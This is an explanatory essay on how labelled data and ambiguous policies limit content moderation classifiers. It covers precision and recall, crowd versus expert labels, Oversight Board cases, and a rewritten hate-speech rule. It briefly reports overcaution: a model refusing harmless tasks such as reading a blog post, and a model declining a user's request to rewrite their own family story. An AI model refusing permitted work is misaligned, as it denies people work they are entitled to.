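# How the quality of labelled data limits content moderation classifiers, and how labels are kept true to policy

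## How a moderation classifier is made from labelled examples

Content moderation is the work of finding material that breaks a service's written rules, called its policy, and acting on it. Social networks moderate posts, search engines moderate advertisements, and AI companies moderate users' prompts and their models' responses. Nobody can apply a policy by hand to everything that passes through a large service. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google search advertising system that handles about 100 billion pairs of search query and advertisement a day. Most verdicts therefore come from classifiers, which are programs that take one item and return a judgement on it.

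Engineers can write some of these programs as explicit rules, such as lists of banned words, but such rules miss new or rephrased content. Classifiers therefore usually learn from examples. People, or other models, review thousands or millions of items and give each a verdict, called a label, such as "violates" or "does not violate". A training procedure then adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels. The labels strongly affect how well the classifier can perform and how reliably anyone can measure its performance.

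### From written policy to action

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) documents the whole process for a system OpenAI built to check text going into and coming out of its language models. The system's policy has five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Few cases can be decided from a word like "hateful" alone, so the team divided some categories further. Hate, for example, has one subcategory that includes calls for violence against a group and another that includes derogatory stereotypes. Both count as undesired, but neutral mentions of a group's identity and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them do not.

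Large platforms usually keep this finer detail out of the public rules. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff translate broad community guidelines into enforcement guidelines, which are detailed internal documents for the teams that enforce the rules. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that these guidelines become so exacting because platforms want hundreds or thousands of reviewers to reach the same verdict. Policy writers therefore aim for "black and white codes" that leave little to individual judgement, and add instructions for when a reviewer should escalate a case.

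Reviewers then apply the guideline to each item. At OpenAI, outside annotators did most of this labelling, and internal auditors checked samples of their work. The two groups met regularly to discuss borderline cases, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

To train its classifier, the OpenAI team took a language model that had already learned from a large body of general text and replaced its last layer with eight small output networks, one for each category or severe subcategory the team wanted to detect. Each network returns a score between 0 and 1. For each training example, a formula compares the score with the label and returns a penalty, and the training procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. A common penalty for a score p is −ln(p) when the label is "violates" and −ln(1 − p) when the label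 is "does not violate".

Suppose a reviewer mistakenly labels a death threat "does not violate". Under that formula, an appropriate score of 0.95 receives a penalty of about 3.0, while a score of 0.05 receives a penalty of about 0.05. Training pushes the model towards the reviewer's mistake because the penalty is calculated from the label, not the text of the policy.

Once trained, the classifier gives each new item a score, and the service sets a threshold above which it acts. It may set more than one, for example to delete items above a higher threshold and send those between it and a lower one to a human reviewer. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how, on Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. Meta ranks the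 posts awaiting review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate the policy. It uses every decision the reviewers make as further training data, so the classifier's predictions partly determine which examples its next version is trained on.

In AI systems the steps are much the same, though the items and the actions differ. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) starts from a usage policy, which classifiers enforce during conversations. These classifiers are versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, prompted or specially trained for the task. When one detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, stop the answer altogether, or warn the user and in severe cases close the account. The item to judge may be a prompt alone or a prompt together with its response, and the two can deserve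 different verdicts, since a polite refusal is a safe response to a dangerous request. Context also matters in advertising. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for a "Night Out Dress", harmless in itself, that appears when someone searches for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation.

### Who produces the labels

Tian and colleagues arrange Pinterest's sources of labels as a pyramid, in which sources nearer the top are more trusted but produce fewer labels. The policy's authors are at the top and make the final decision on what it means. Expert reviewers, on the next level down, are highly trained to apply the policy as its authors read it, and their labels are accurate but expensive. On the level below, large teams of ordinary reviewers and, increasingly, language models do most of the labelling, supervised by experienced leads. On adult content, the language models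 that Pinterest tested did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer and worse than the experts.

Companies also buy labels from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compared crowd labels with expert labels on two tasks in Google's advertising business. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Experts agreed with one another at .81 on the easier task and .78 on the harder one, while crowd workers agreed with the experts at .59 and .41.

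Users also produce labels, often without meaning to. In *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection*, a survey of practice across companies, Yan (2023) notes that LinkedIn treats messages as examples of harassment when members report them as such, and can treat one member blocking another as a vaguer sign of harassment.

In some projects, language models have become the largest source of labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million examples, assembled for Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers for AI prompts and responses. Several versions of the team's own Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, and the team used a small set of human labels to guide and check the voting. In Google's advertising system, a large "teacher" model learns from human labels and then labels billions of examples. The small, fast "student" model that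 does the filtering learns only from the teacher's labels.

Human decisions still inform such arrangements, but at an earlier stage. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, and that these models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals.

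Developers use the same kind of labels to train a classifier and to test it, whoever made the labels. They hold some labelled items back from training so that the classifier is tested on items it has not seen and cannot do well by memory alone. Krause and Chang, for example, randomly split each batch of expert labels into one part for training and one for evaluation. In both uses, the labels treated as correct are called ground truth, although they are usually recorded opinions and less certain than the term suggests.

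### Counting the errors

A test compares the classifier's decision on each item with the item's label. For example, a test might contain 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are labelled "violates".

| | Label: violates | Label: does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 200 | 98,600 | 98,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

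The 400 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 200 violating posts that it missed are false negatives. The other standard terms are all defined using these four inner cells.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all content that violates the policy: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really violate: 800 of 1,200, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of violating items that the classifier flags: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
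- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags: 400 of 99,000, or 0.4%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 99.4% in this example, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Markov and colleagues avoided accuracy for this reason when they audited their annotators.

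Real prevalence is often far below 1%. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. Fewer than 1% of the advertisements that Krause and Chang's system receives are clickbait. Bullying made up 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in early 2025, according to Meta figures reported by TechRound, though its share of posts may differ. Low prevalence lowers precision. If only 100 of the 100,000 posts violated the policy, a classifier with the same recall and the same false positive rate would flag 80 of them along with about 400 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 67% to about 17% only because there were fewer violations to find.

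Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the first example, lowering it might raise the number of violating posts caught from 800 to 900, but also raise false positives from 400 to 2,000. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 31%. No formula gives the right setting, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Google's advertising classifier, which runs after coarser filters, removes only about one offer in 10,000. Anthropic seems to have chosen a stricter setting when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, judging by complaints that InternetUA (2026) relayed from TechCrunch in *Блокує безпечні промпти* ("Blocks safe prompts"). A security researcher at IBM wrote that the model refused harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and an engineer at a start-up reported that a request for secure code moved the user to an older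 model. The engineer still thought it sensible to start strict and loosen the filters later.

All of these measures need labels, even when none are mentioned. Google reports in its *Ads Safety Report* (2026) that it blocked over 99% of policy-violating advertisements before they ran. This is recall, so to calculate it Google must have some count of the violating advertisements that got through.

### The argument that labels set the limit

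The case for worrying about labels has three premises.

1. A trained classifier learns to reproduce its labels.
2. Developers judge the classifier by how well it agrees with labels.
3. Labels often depart from policy intent, that is, from what the policy's authors meant a rule to cover and to leave alone.

If all three hold, a classifier will learn the errors in its labels, and testing it against labels with the same errors will not reveal them.

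The core of the first premise follows from the penalty formula, and Google's experience supports it. Kumar and colleagues' earlier classifier learned only from human labels, which were scarce, and inconsistent on borderline advertisements. Making the model more complex did not improve performance, which stayed "capped by the quality of human annotations", and deeper versions often became more confident in wrong predictions.

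Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that staff compare a new AI system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before the system can act on posts. Meta reports that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) relays accounts from the Guardian in which employees describe systems that miss nuance and take down acceptable posts. Both could be true, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages or on some topics gets worse. But Meta can only count mistakes by comparing decisions with verdicts it treats as correct, so its figure is only as reliable as those verdicts.

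The third premise is about how often things go wrong, so it needs the most evidence. The gap between crowd workers and experts at Google is some evidence, provided the experts read the policy as its writers do, though Krause and Chang themselves do not assume that such ambiguous questions have a ground truth. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, which produces inconsistent labels that confuse the model. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines two public datasets of AI prompts and responses and finds that annotators disagreed because they made mistakes, because the policy did not settle the case, and because they held different values, for instance about whether a factual answer on sexual behaviour is safe. The Qwen Team also acknowledges errors in its training labels.

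One objection to this argument is that random labelling errors average out. If reviewers mislabel one post in twenty, and the errors are not concentrated in any particular kind of post, most examples of each kind will still have the right label. A model trained on enough of them will learn that label.

A good model can be more accurate than its labels. Kumar and colleagues built a separate, larger model to rate advertisements and compared its ratings with those of expert reviewers on difficult borderline cases. When the model and a reviewer disagreed, a panel of policy experts made the final decision, and it agreed with the model more often than with the reviewer.

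The most far-reaching objection is that a platform could add a rule by writing it down and giving it to the model, without collecting any training labels for it. This would require a policy-reading classifier, which receives the policy text along with each item and judges the item by that text. Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE to work this way, and they describe the change as "turning an ML task into a policy writing task".

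## What makes a moderation label correct

Even a classifier that reads the policy has to be tested against correct labels. In some fields it is easy to say what a correct label is. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a kayak that a well-known image dataset labels as a dolphin. That label is wrong in any context. The paper contrasts it with "offensive", because the same sentence can be offensive in one setting and normal in another.

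A moderation label also depends on something outside the post. "Violates" describes how a post stands to a rule, much as "illegally parked" describes how a car stands to a parking regulation, and nobody can settle the matter by looking harder at the car. Ground truth in moderation is therefore the verdict that the rule gives for the item. The trouble is that people look for that verdict in at least five places:

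1. the majority view of ordinary people
2. the verdict of an expert reviewer
3. the letter of the policy, which is its wording, strictly read
4. the policy's intent
5. the platform's past decisions on similar content

The choice among the five matters for hard cases but makes no difference for most content. Under any of them, a holiday photograph is acceptable and a credible death threat is not.

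### Where the five come apart

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It combined eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human involvement. The user took the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta (then called Facebook).

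The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* decision compares two sets of rules. Instagram's short Community Guidelines prohibited nudity. The longer version made exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars, but did not mention breast cancer awareness. Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied on Instagram, listed breast cancer awareness as an exception. The post therefore violated Instagram's guidelines as written but was allowed under Facebook's standards. The purpose of the nudity rule was easier to establish. Facebook said it restricted nudity because some people are sensitive to it and because the rule helps to stop non-consensual or underage images, and the Board saw no indication of non-consensual imagery. The company agreed that the removal was a mistake and restored the post in December, two months after the awareness campaign.

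If an engineer had used the platform's own record as ground truth, this post would have entered the training data labelled "violates", and similar posts probably would have too. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that the company later improved how its systems recognise a breast cancer context from text. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the systems would previously have removed without review. Some of those posts may have been real violations.

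Slurs cause a similar problem, because the same word can be an attack, a quotation or a term of pride. The Forward reported that Meta removed a post as hate speech even though it showed an interview with the rapper Ye alongside a video of a reporter condemning his remarks. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) decision concerns an Instagram account about queer Arab culture that posted pictures of Arabic slurs for effeminate men. The caption said that the user did not condone the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

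Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed that post one after another. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. A majority vote among them would label it "violates". A Meta employee then happened to flag the post to an internal team, which decided that it was allowed. The Oversight Board agreed and called the removal a clear error. The policy's list of prohibited content banned slurs, but its introductory rationale made exceptions for condemning slurs and for using them in an empowering way, so someone who labelled from the list alone would get this post wrong.

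Meta still makes this kind of mistake. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) decision covers five more posts, which users published between April and November 2025. In one, a drag queen in Greece described themselves with a slur for gay men. In another, a Facebook user in Ecuador affectionately called a friend "my cholo", a word with a history as an insult to indigenous and mixed-race people. Only one of the five posts was in English. Meta removed them all, then restored them after the Oversight Board raised the cases. Five selected cases cannot show how common the error is.

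### Asking for opinions and asking people to apply a rule

Labelling by the majority view of ordinary people is sound for some purposes. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of labelling material about which people hold different but valid beliefs. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set those views aside and apply a single belief set out in the guidelines. Content moderation is their example of a prescriptive use, because a company needs models that apply its policy. They object mainly to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because such data neither record the range of opinion properly nor encode one rule consistently.

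They also ran an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group was given detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but was given only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of the kappa statistic for more than two annotators), was .20 in the first group, .78 in the second and .15 in the third.

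The third group matters most for moderation. Its members had instructions to apply criteria, yet they agreed with one another no more than people giving their opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. When a rule is barely written down, annotators seem to fall back on their own views. But the second group's agreement of .78 does not mean its labels were correct, because the experiment compared annotators only with one another, and twenty people can share a misreading.

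Wang, Díaz and colleagues at Google (2023) compared crowd and expert judgements of chatbot safety in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The dataset's creators had recruited 123 raters in the United States, in roughly equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and the institution's own policies. Wang and colleagues dropped 19 raters whose answers looked careless and compared the other 104 raters' answers with one gold label per conversation from trust and safety experts, who typically write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations.

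| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 20% | 4% |
| Crowd majority: safe | 30% | 46% |

The crowd and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the crowd was more lenient. If the experts' labels are treated as the ground truth, the crowd majority had a recall of only 40%. Overall agreement was .20 on a version of kappa that compares two groups of raters. Agreement by category ranged from .40 for political affiliation down to .13 for the institution's own policies. The crowd and the experts cited those policies about equally often, but for different conversations.

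Two of the conversations help explain the numbers. In one, a user wished the chatbot a happy Fourth of July and talked about letting off fireworks, and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked this as unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, but a rater who didn't know that rule would be unlikely to guess it. In the other, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered "Great!" The experts called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters and 59% of Asian raters, but only 44% of White raters. The majority label for that conversation would therefore depend on the racial makeup of the group of raters.

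Wang and colleagues propose treating such gaps as differences in expertise rather than crowd errors. In their account, experts know an institution's policies and the reasons for them, while crowd raters know from their own lives what hurts people. They suggest taking some ground truth from each group. The very low agreement on policy-specific questions fits their claim about experts. But the dataset has only one expert label per conversation and no information about who the experts were, so it can't show how often a second expert would have agreed with the crowd. And although the crowd's knowledge of harm is real, it mostly helps in judging whether a policy is good. If a policy forbids a chatbot to discuss fireworks, a reply about fireworks violates it even if every rater finds the reply harmless.

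### Asking about features and asking about violations

If the labels should follow the rule, a natural way to get them is to break the rule into factual questions. For a forum that bans obscene language, annotators can record whether each comment contains obscene language, and a program can turn every "yes" into "violates". Logically, this should give the same result as asking people directly whether the comment breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

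They wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule they took 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people judge every item in each of two conditions. In the feature condition, participants recorded which of the three features were present, without seeing the rule. If they reported any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. In the violation condition, participants read the rule, judged whether the item broke it and then chose the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the first set of labels descriptive and the second normative. Their "descriptive" does not mean what it means for Röttger and colleagues, both of whose methods they would count as descriptive.)

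Under all four rules, the answers of people who were asked about features amounted to a violation more often. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which people in the feature condition disagreed noticeably with each other, labels differed significantly for 63%.

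One possible explanation is that people who see a rule also learn the setting, and may judge "high skin exposure" differently with an office in mind. To test this, the researchers told another group about the setting but not the rule, and a significant gap remained. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did the order in which participants gave the verdict and the features. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A mistaken finding of guilt may harm someone, whereas a mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world.

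The difference carried over into classifiers when the team trained models on each set of labels and tested them all against labels from the violation condition. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives in all four settings. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to violation labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%.

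The experiment used invented rules and paid workers from a single website, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the setting closest to content moderation showed one of the smaller gaps. It also does not establish which labels are correct. Balagopalan and colleagues favour the violation labels because they take the aim to be reproducing human judgement. A platform may have another aim, since it wants its reviewers to use as little discretion as possible. If the policy's writers want every short skirt counted, a reviewer who lets a borderline one pass has made an error. If they meant to catch only clear cases, the feature labels are too harsh. The wording of the question given to annotators therefore decides part of the policy, often without the policy's writers noticing.

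### When the letter and the intent conflict

Platforms sometimes openly make exceptions to the literal wording of their policies. In April 2022, a medical trade union in Sri Lanka asked on Facebook for donations of medicines. The country imported 85% of its medical supplies and had run out of foreign currency to pay for them. Meta's policy on restricted goods prohibited requests for pharmaceutical drugs, but Meta kept the post up under a "spirit of the policy" allowance, according to the Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) decision. Meta grants these allowances when a policy's stated rationale and the company's values require a different outcome from a strict reading. The policy's rationale was to encourage safety and deter harmful activity, and a shortage of medicine plainly endangered safety.

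The Oversight Board found that the post violated the rule but that Meta was right to leave it up. The public rule had an exception for posts that discuss the "affordability, accessibility or efficacy" of drugs, so someone with only that text could reasonably have decided that a plea during a shortage qualified and labelled the post as allowed. The Board ruled the exception out because Meta's internal guidelines gave narrower examples, such as mentioning a discount or suggesting a pharmacy.

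A policy's intent can also extend a rule beyond its wording. Meta removed a video of a beautician preparing a 14-year-old girl for marriage, reasoning that the spirit of its exploitation policy covered support for child marriage. The Oversight Board found that the explicit ban on facilitating forced marriage already applied. Both interpretations lead to the same label for this video, but they would lead to different labels for a post that merely praised child marriage, so a correct label can still leave it unclear how to label a similar post.

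### Past decisions as ground truth

Platforms hold huge numbers of past decisions, which are cheap to use as labels. The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, and Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked some of them in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. Two of the researchers independently judged 4,000 posts against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The sample included 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, drawn equally from nine categories, and the researchers judged 83.7% of these unsafe. Another 1,000 were unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and they judged 34.6% of these unsafe.

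By these figures, Bluesky's decisions include many errors of both kinds, particularly near the boundary. But some of the apparent errors may be the researchers' own, because they are not expert moderators and Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow.

Past decisions carry information about a policy. Majumdar and colleagues compare civil law, which relies on written codes, with common law, which relies on earlier rulings. They gave general-purpose AI models either the full text of the policy or a set of past decisions, and tested them on a random sample of posts. The best model reached an F1 of .60 with the text, and .59 with ten typical examples of each kind of violation and ten safe posts. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts in the sample were unsafe, too few for that difference to be meaningful. The choice of examples mattered more. When the researchers selected the past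 decisions most similar to the post under review, performance dropped sharply because the models flagged too many posts.

A record of past verdicts is also less useful when it leaves out the reasons for them. Meta could not explain why three moderators had misjudged the post about Arabic words, because its reviewers do not record their reasons. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators in most projects usually do not record which guideline they relied on either, so the link between label and rule is lost. The paper proposes recording the guideline along with the label. A later reader could then tell whether a moderator overlooked an exception or considered it and decided that it did not apply.

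### One post, several correct labels

The Brazilian post violated one text and complied with another, and neither label was a mistake about the photograph. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out more generally that one policy may permit or even promote content that another prohibits. A label therefore depends on both the item with its context, x, and the policy in force, P, and can be written L(x, P). Ground truth is called policy-conditioned because L(x, P₁) can be "violates" and L(x, P₂) "does not violate" without contradiction.

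Arhin and colleagues took 100 texts from each of three public datasets of toxic language and gave each text three labels. The strict label depended on whether certain words appeared. For the relaxed label, annotators considered whether the text could still count as normal, and for the third, whether it would be normal coming from a member of the group it mentioned. The same text often received different labels. In effect the team applied three short policies, though they described this as labelling for different contexts. The third policy was a rule about reclaimed slurs.

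P has to include the version of the policy as well as its name. Meta's allowance for Sri Lanka ran from 27 April to 10 November 2022. A request for donated medicine was acceptable on the last day of that period and a violation afterwards, although the public wording of the rule had not changed. Where the post came from also mattered. Meta told the Oversight Board that the allowance "may" also cover posts in Sinhala from outside Sri Lanka, and did not mention posts in Tamil, the country's other official language. Someone who finds such a request in an old dataset with the label "does not violate" cannot tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or applied the allowance correctly unless they know which policy the reviewer used, and when and where it applied.

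### Whether anyone can know what a policy intends

If a policy's wording can give the wrong answer and past decisions can be mistaken, the policy's intent looks like the best standard. But that intent may not be definite. Policies have many authors, who disagree, change jobs and never thought about most of the cases that later arise. Platforms deal with this by asking an expert. "Intent" may then mean only what the expert decides, in which case no expert label could be wrong.

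A policy's intent can arguably be established from its stated rationale and earlier rulings on disputed cases. Anyone can then use that record to argue that a label is wrong, whoever produced it. In the case of the post about Arabic words, Meta's published rationale contained the exceptions. The Oversight Board had held in earlier cases that users need not declare their purpose if the context makes it clear, and this user had declared it anyway. The Board could therefore show that three fluent reviewers had erred. Expert labels also resemble readings of a shared standard more than personal rulings. Krause and Chang's experts largely agreed with one another, although shared training could also lead experts to make the same mistakes.

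The record does not cover every case. In Sri Lanka, the aim of encouraging safety counted in favour of donations because people needed medicine, but also against them because the World Health Organization warns that donated drugs may be expired or badly stored. Meta had made similar allowances for Lebanon and Cuba, but it told the Oversight Board that its criteria vary with the policy and the crisis, and the Board could find no clear criteria. Meta seems to have decided what its policy would mean for Sri Lanka, rather than discovered what the policy's writers had always meant. Later labels could still be judged correct or incorrect against that decision.

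Rulings from outside the company can be weak evidence of what a policy was intended to mean. The Oversight Board also applies human rights standards, which may lead it away from what Meta's policy writers intended. Its summary decisions, including the one on the five reclaimed slurs, do not set precedents.

Majumdar and colleagues give some idea of how well people agree when they have only the policy text. Two of the researchers reviewed posts on which two AI models had disagreed, and judged which model had made the better decision and which had better support from the policy. They agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of .27 on the decisions and .25 on the support. The posts were unusually hard and the judges had no adjudicated cases to consult, so the result is not evidence against using precedents. It does suggest that a careful reading of the policy will not produce one correct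 label for such posts. They are best labelled "undecided" until someone with authority over the policy rules on them.

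## How ambiguous policies produce inconsistent labels

A policy is ambiguous about a post when its text doesn't determine one verdict, so the post stays "undecided". Two reviewers can read the text carefully, know everything relevant about the post and still reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. If they have to choose between "violates" and "does not violate", their labels will differ, and this difference looks the same in the data as one caused by a tired reviewer.

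### Ambiguity and other causes of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* tries to separate the causes, using the same 350 provoked chatbot conversations on which Google's researchers compared crowd and expert labels. For each rater, the paper fits a few simple rules that predict the rater's labels from the conversation's content, then compares them with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

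Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot answered safely. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply, and better training would help. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts labelled those replies safe, but the policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough. More training on the same text would not settle that question, so the policy needs rewording.

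Differences in values are harder to separate from ambiguity. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A policy could require chatbots to correct false claims, but its writer would be siding with one group, and according to the paper, the boundary between ambiguity and differing values is often blurry. Clear rules partly solve this problem in moderation, because a reviewer who thinks a rule is wrong can still apply it. Differences in values therefore cause inconsistent labels mostly where the policy is open to interpretation.

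Reviewers may also lack the facts they need to apply a rule, even a clear one. Majumdar and colleagues point out that whether a reply is rude can depend on the conversation around it, which their dataset of Bluesky posts leaves out. Sometimes the content itself has two meanings. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which is about judging whether one sentence follows from another, treats ambiguous sentences and incomplete instructions as separate sources of disagreement, and notes that clearer instructions can often fix the second.

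On a real platform, these causes are mixed together. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions by moderators of 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, in *The Gray Area*. In about one case in seven, moderators had made opposite decisions on the same content. Disputes were relatively common over trolling and brigading (organised disruption by outsiders), where the verdict depends on an intention that moderators cannot see. Spam and formatting violations were more common among the undisputed cases. Not all of the disputes came from ambiguous policy, however. Almost half involved a bot, and people usually reversed the bots' removals. When one human moderator overruled another, the second had on average 51 days more experience, so some of the first decisions were probably beginners' mistakes.

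The pattern of disagreement over time can help distinguish ambiguity from poor work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines sentiment labels for political texts in Setswana. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair, because indirect criticism in Setswana falls between stating a fact and expressing a feeling. In the later batches, confusion increased between all pairs of labels, which suggests that the annotation process had got worse.

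By that test, *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) dismisses ambiguity too quickly. Annotators first labelled about 50 trial items to expose missing rules. The researchers then revised the guidelines, and five annotators labelled each item in the main dataset. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items. The paper argues that unclear guidelines would have made this happen much more often. But an unclear rule often has just two plausible readings, and would then split five annotators three to two. Trial labelling still takes little effort and can expose the worst gaps in the guidelines before thousands of items are labelled.

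### Where the ambiguity comes from

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 36% each. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of .42. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. They had built the test scenarios to force a choice between two values, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

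Undefined terms are the simplest source of ambiguity. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) report in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that when a hate speech policy does not list the groups it protects, a language model often leaves some out, such as groups defined by gender, or adds groups that nobody intended, such as hobbyists.

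Other rules cover something that comes in degrees without saying how much is too much. Bluesky, for example, has separate labels for "sexual" content, "porn" and "rude" posts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same full policy, Qwen3.5 often chose "porn" where Gemma 4 chose "sexual", and often accepted posts that Gemma 4 called rude. For those posts, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of "rude", while Qwen3.5 cited the exceptions to it. The two researchers who compared the models' decisions also had trouble with these cases, agreeing on the better decision in only 40% of them.

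A policy with clear terms can also fail to cover a case. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 rated the answer compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. A sentence in the policy saying whether deliberate omissions count as inaccuracy would have resolved the disagreement.

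Finally, two rules can each be clear but require different verdicts. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini labelled the refusal compliant under a principle that lets the assistant push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, while Claude labelled it a violation under an exception that lets users have their own material transformed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that legal systems often resolve such conflicts by ranking the rules, as when federal law in the United States overrides state law. A policy could do the same by stating which rule prevails.

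### One vague rule, rewritten

Chakrabarti and colleagues give "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" as an example of a vague rule. They contrast it with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. A somewhat fuller rewrite, with most of its list of characteristics taken from a sample policy by Willner and Chakrabarti, might read:

> A post violates this rule if it calls for violence against people because of a listed characteristic, calls for taking a legal right away from them because of it, or describes them as less than human because of it. The listed characteristics are race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. A post that repeats such a statement does not violate the rule if it also expressly rejects the statement.

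Suppose two careful reviewers label three posts under the vague rule. Reviewer A takes "offensive" to mean that a post contains insulting words, while reviewer B takes it to mean that the poster shows contempt for the group.

| Post | Vague rule, reviewer A | Vague rule, reviewer B | Rewritten rule, both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A man on my bus shouted that Muslims are vermin. What a disgusting thing to say." | Violates | Does not violate | Does not violate |
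| "Deaf people are lovely, but the law should stop them having children." | Does not violate | Violates | Violates |
| "Women are useless drivers." | Violates | Violates | Does not violate |
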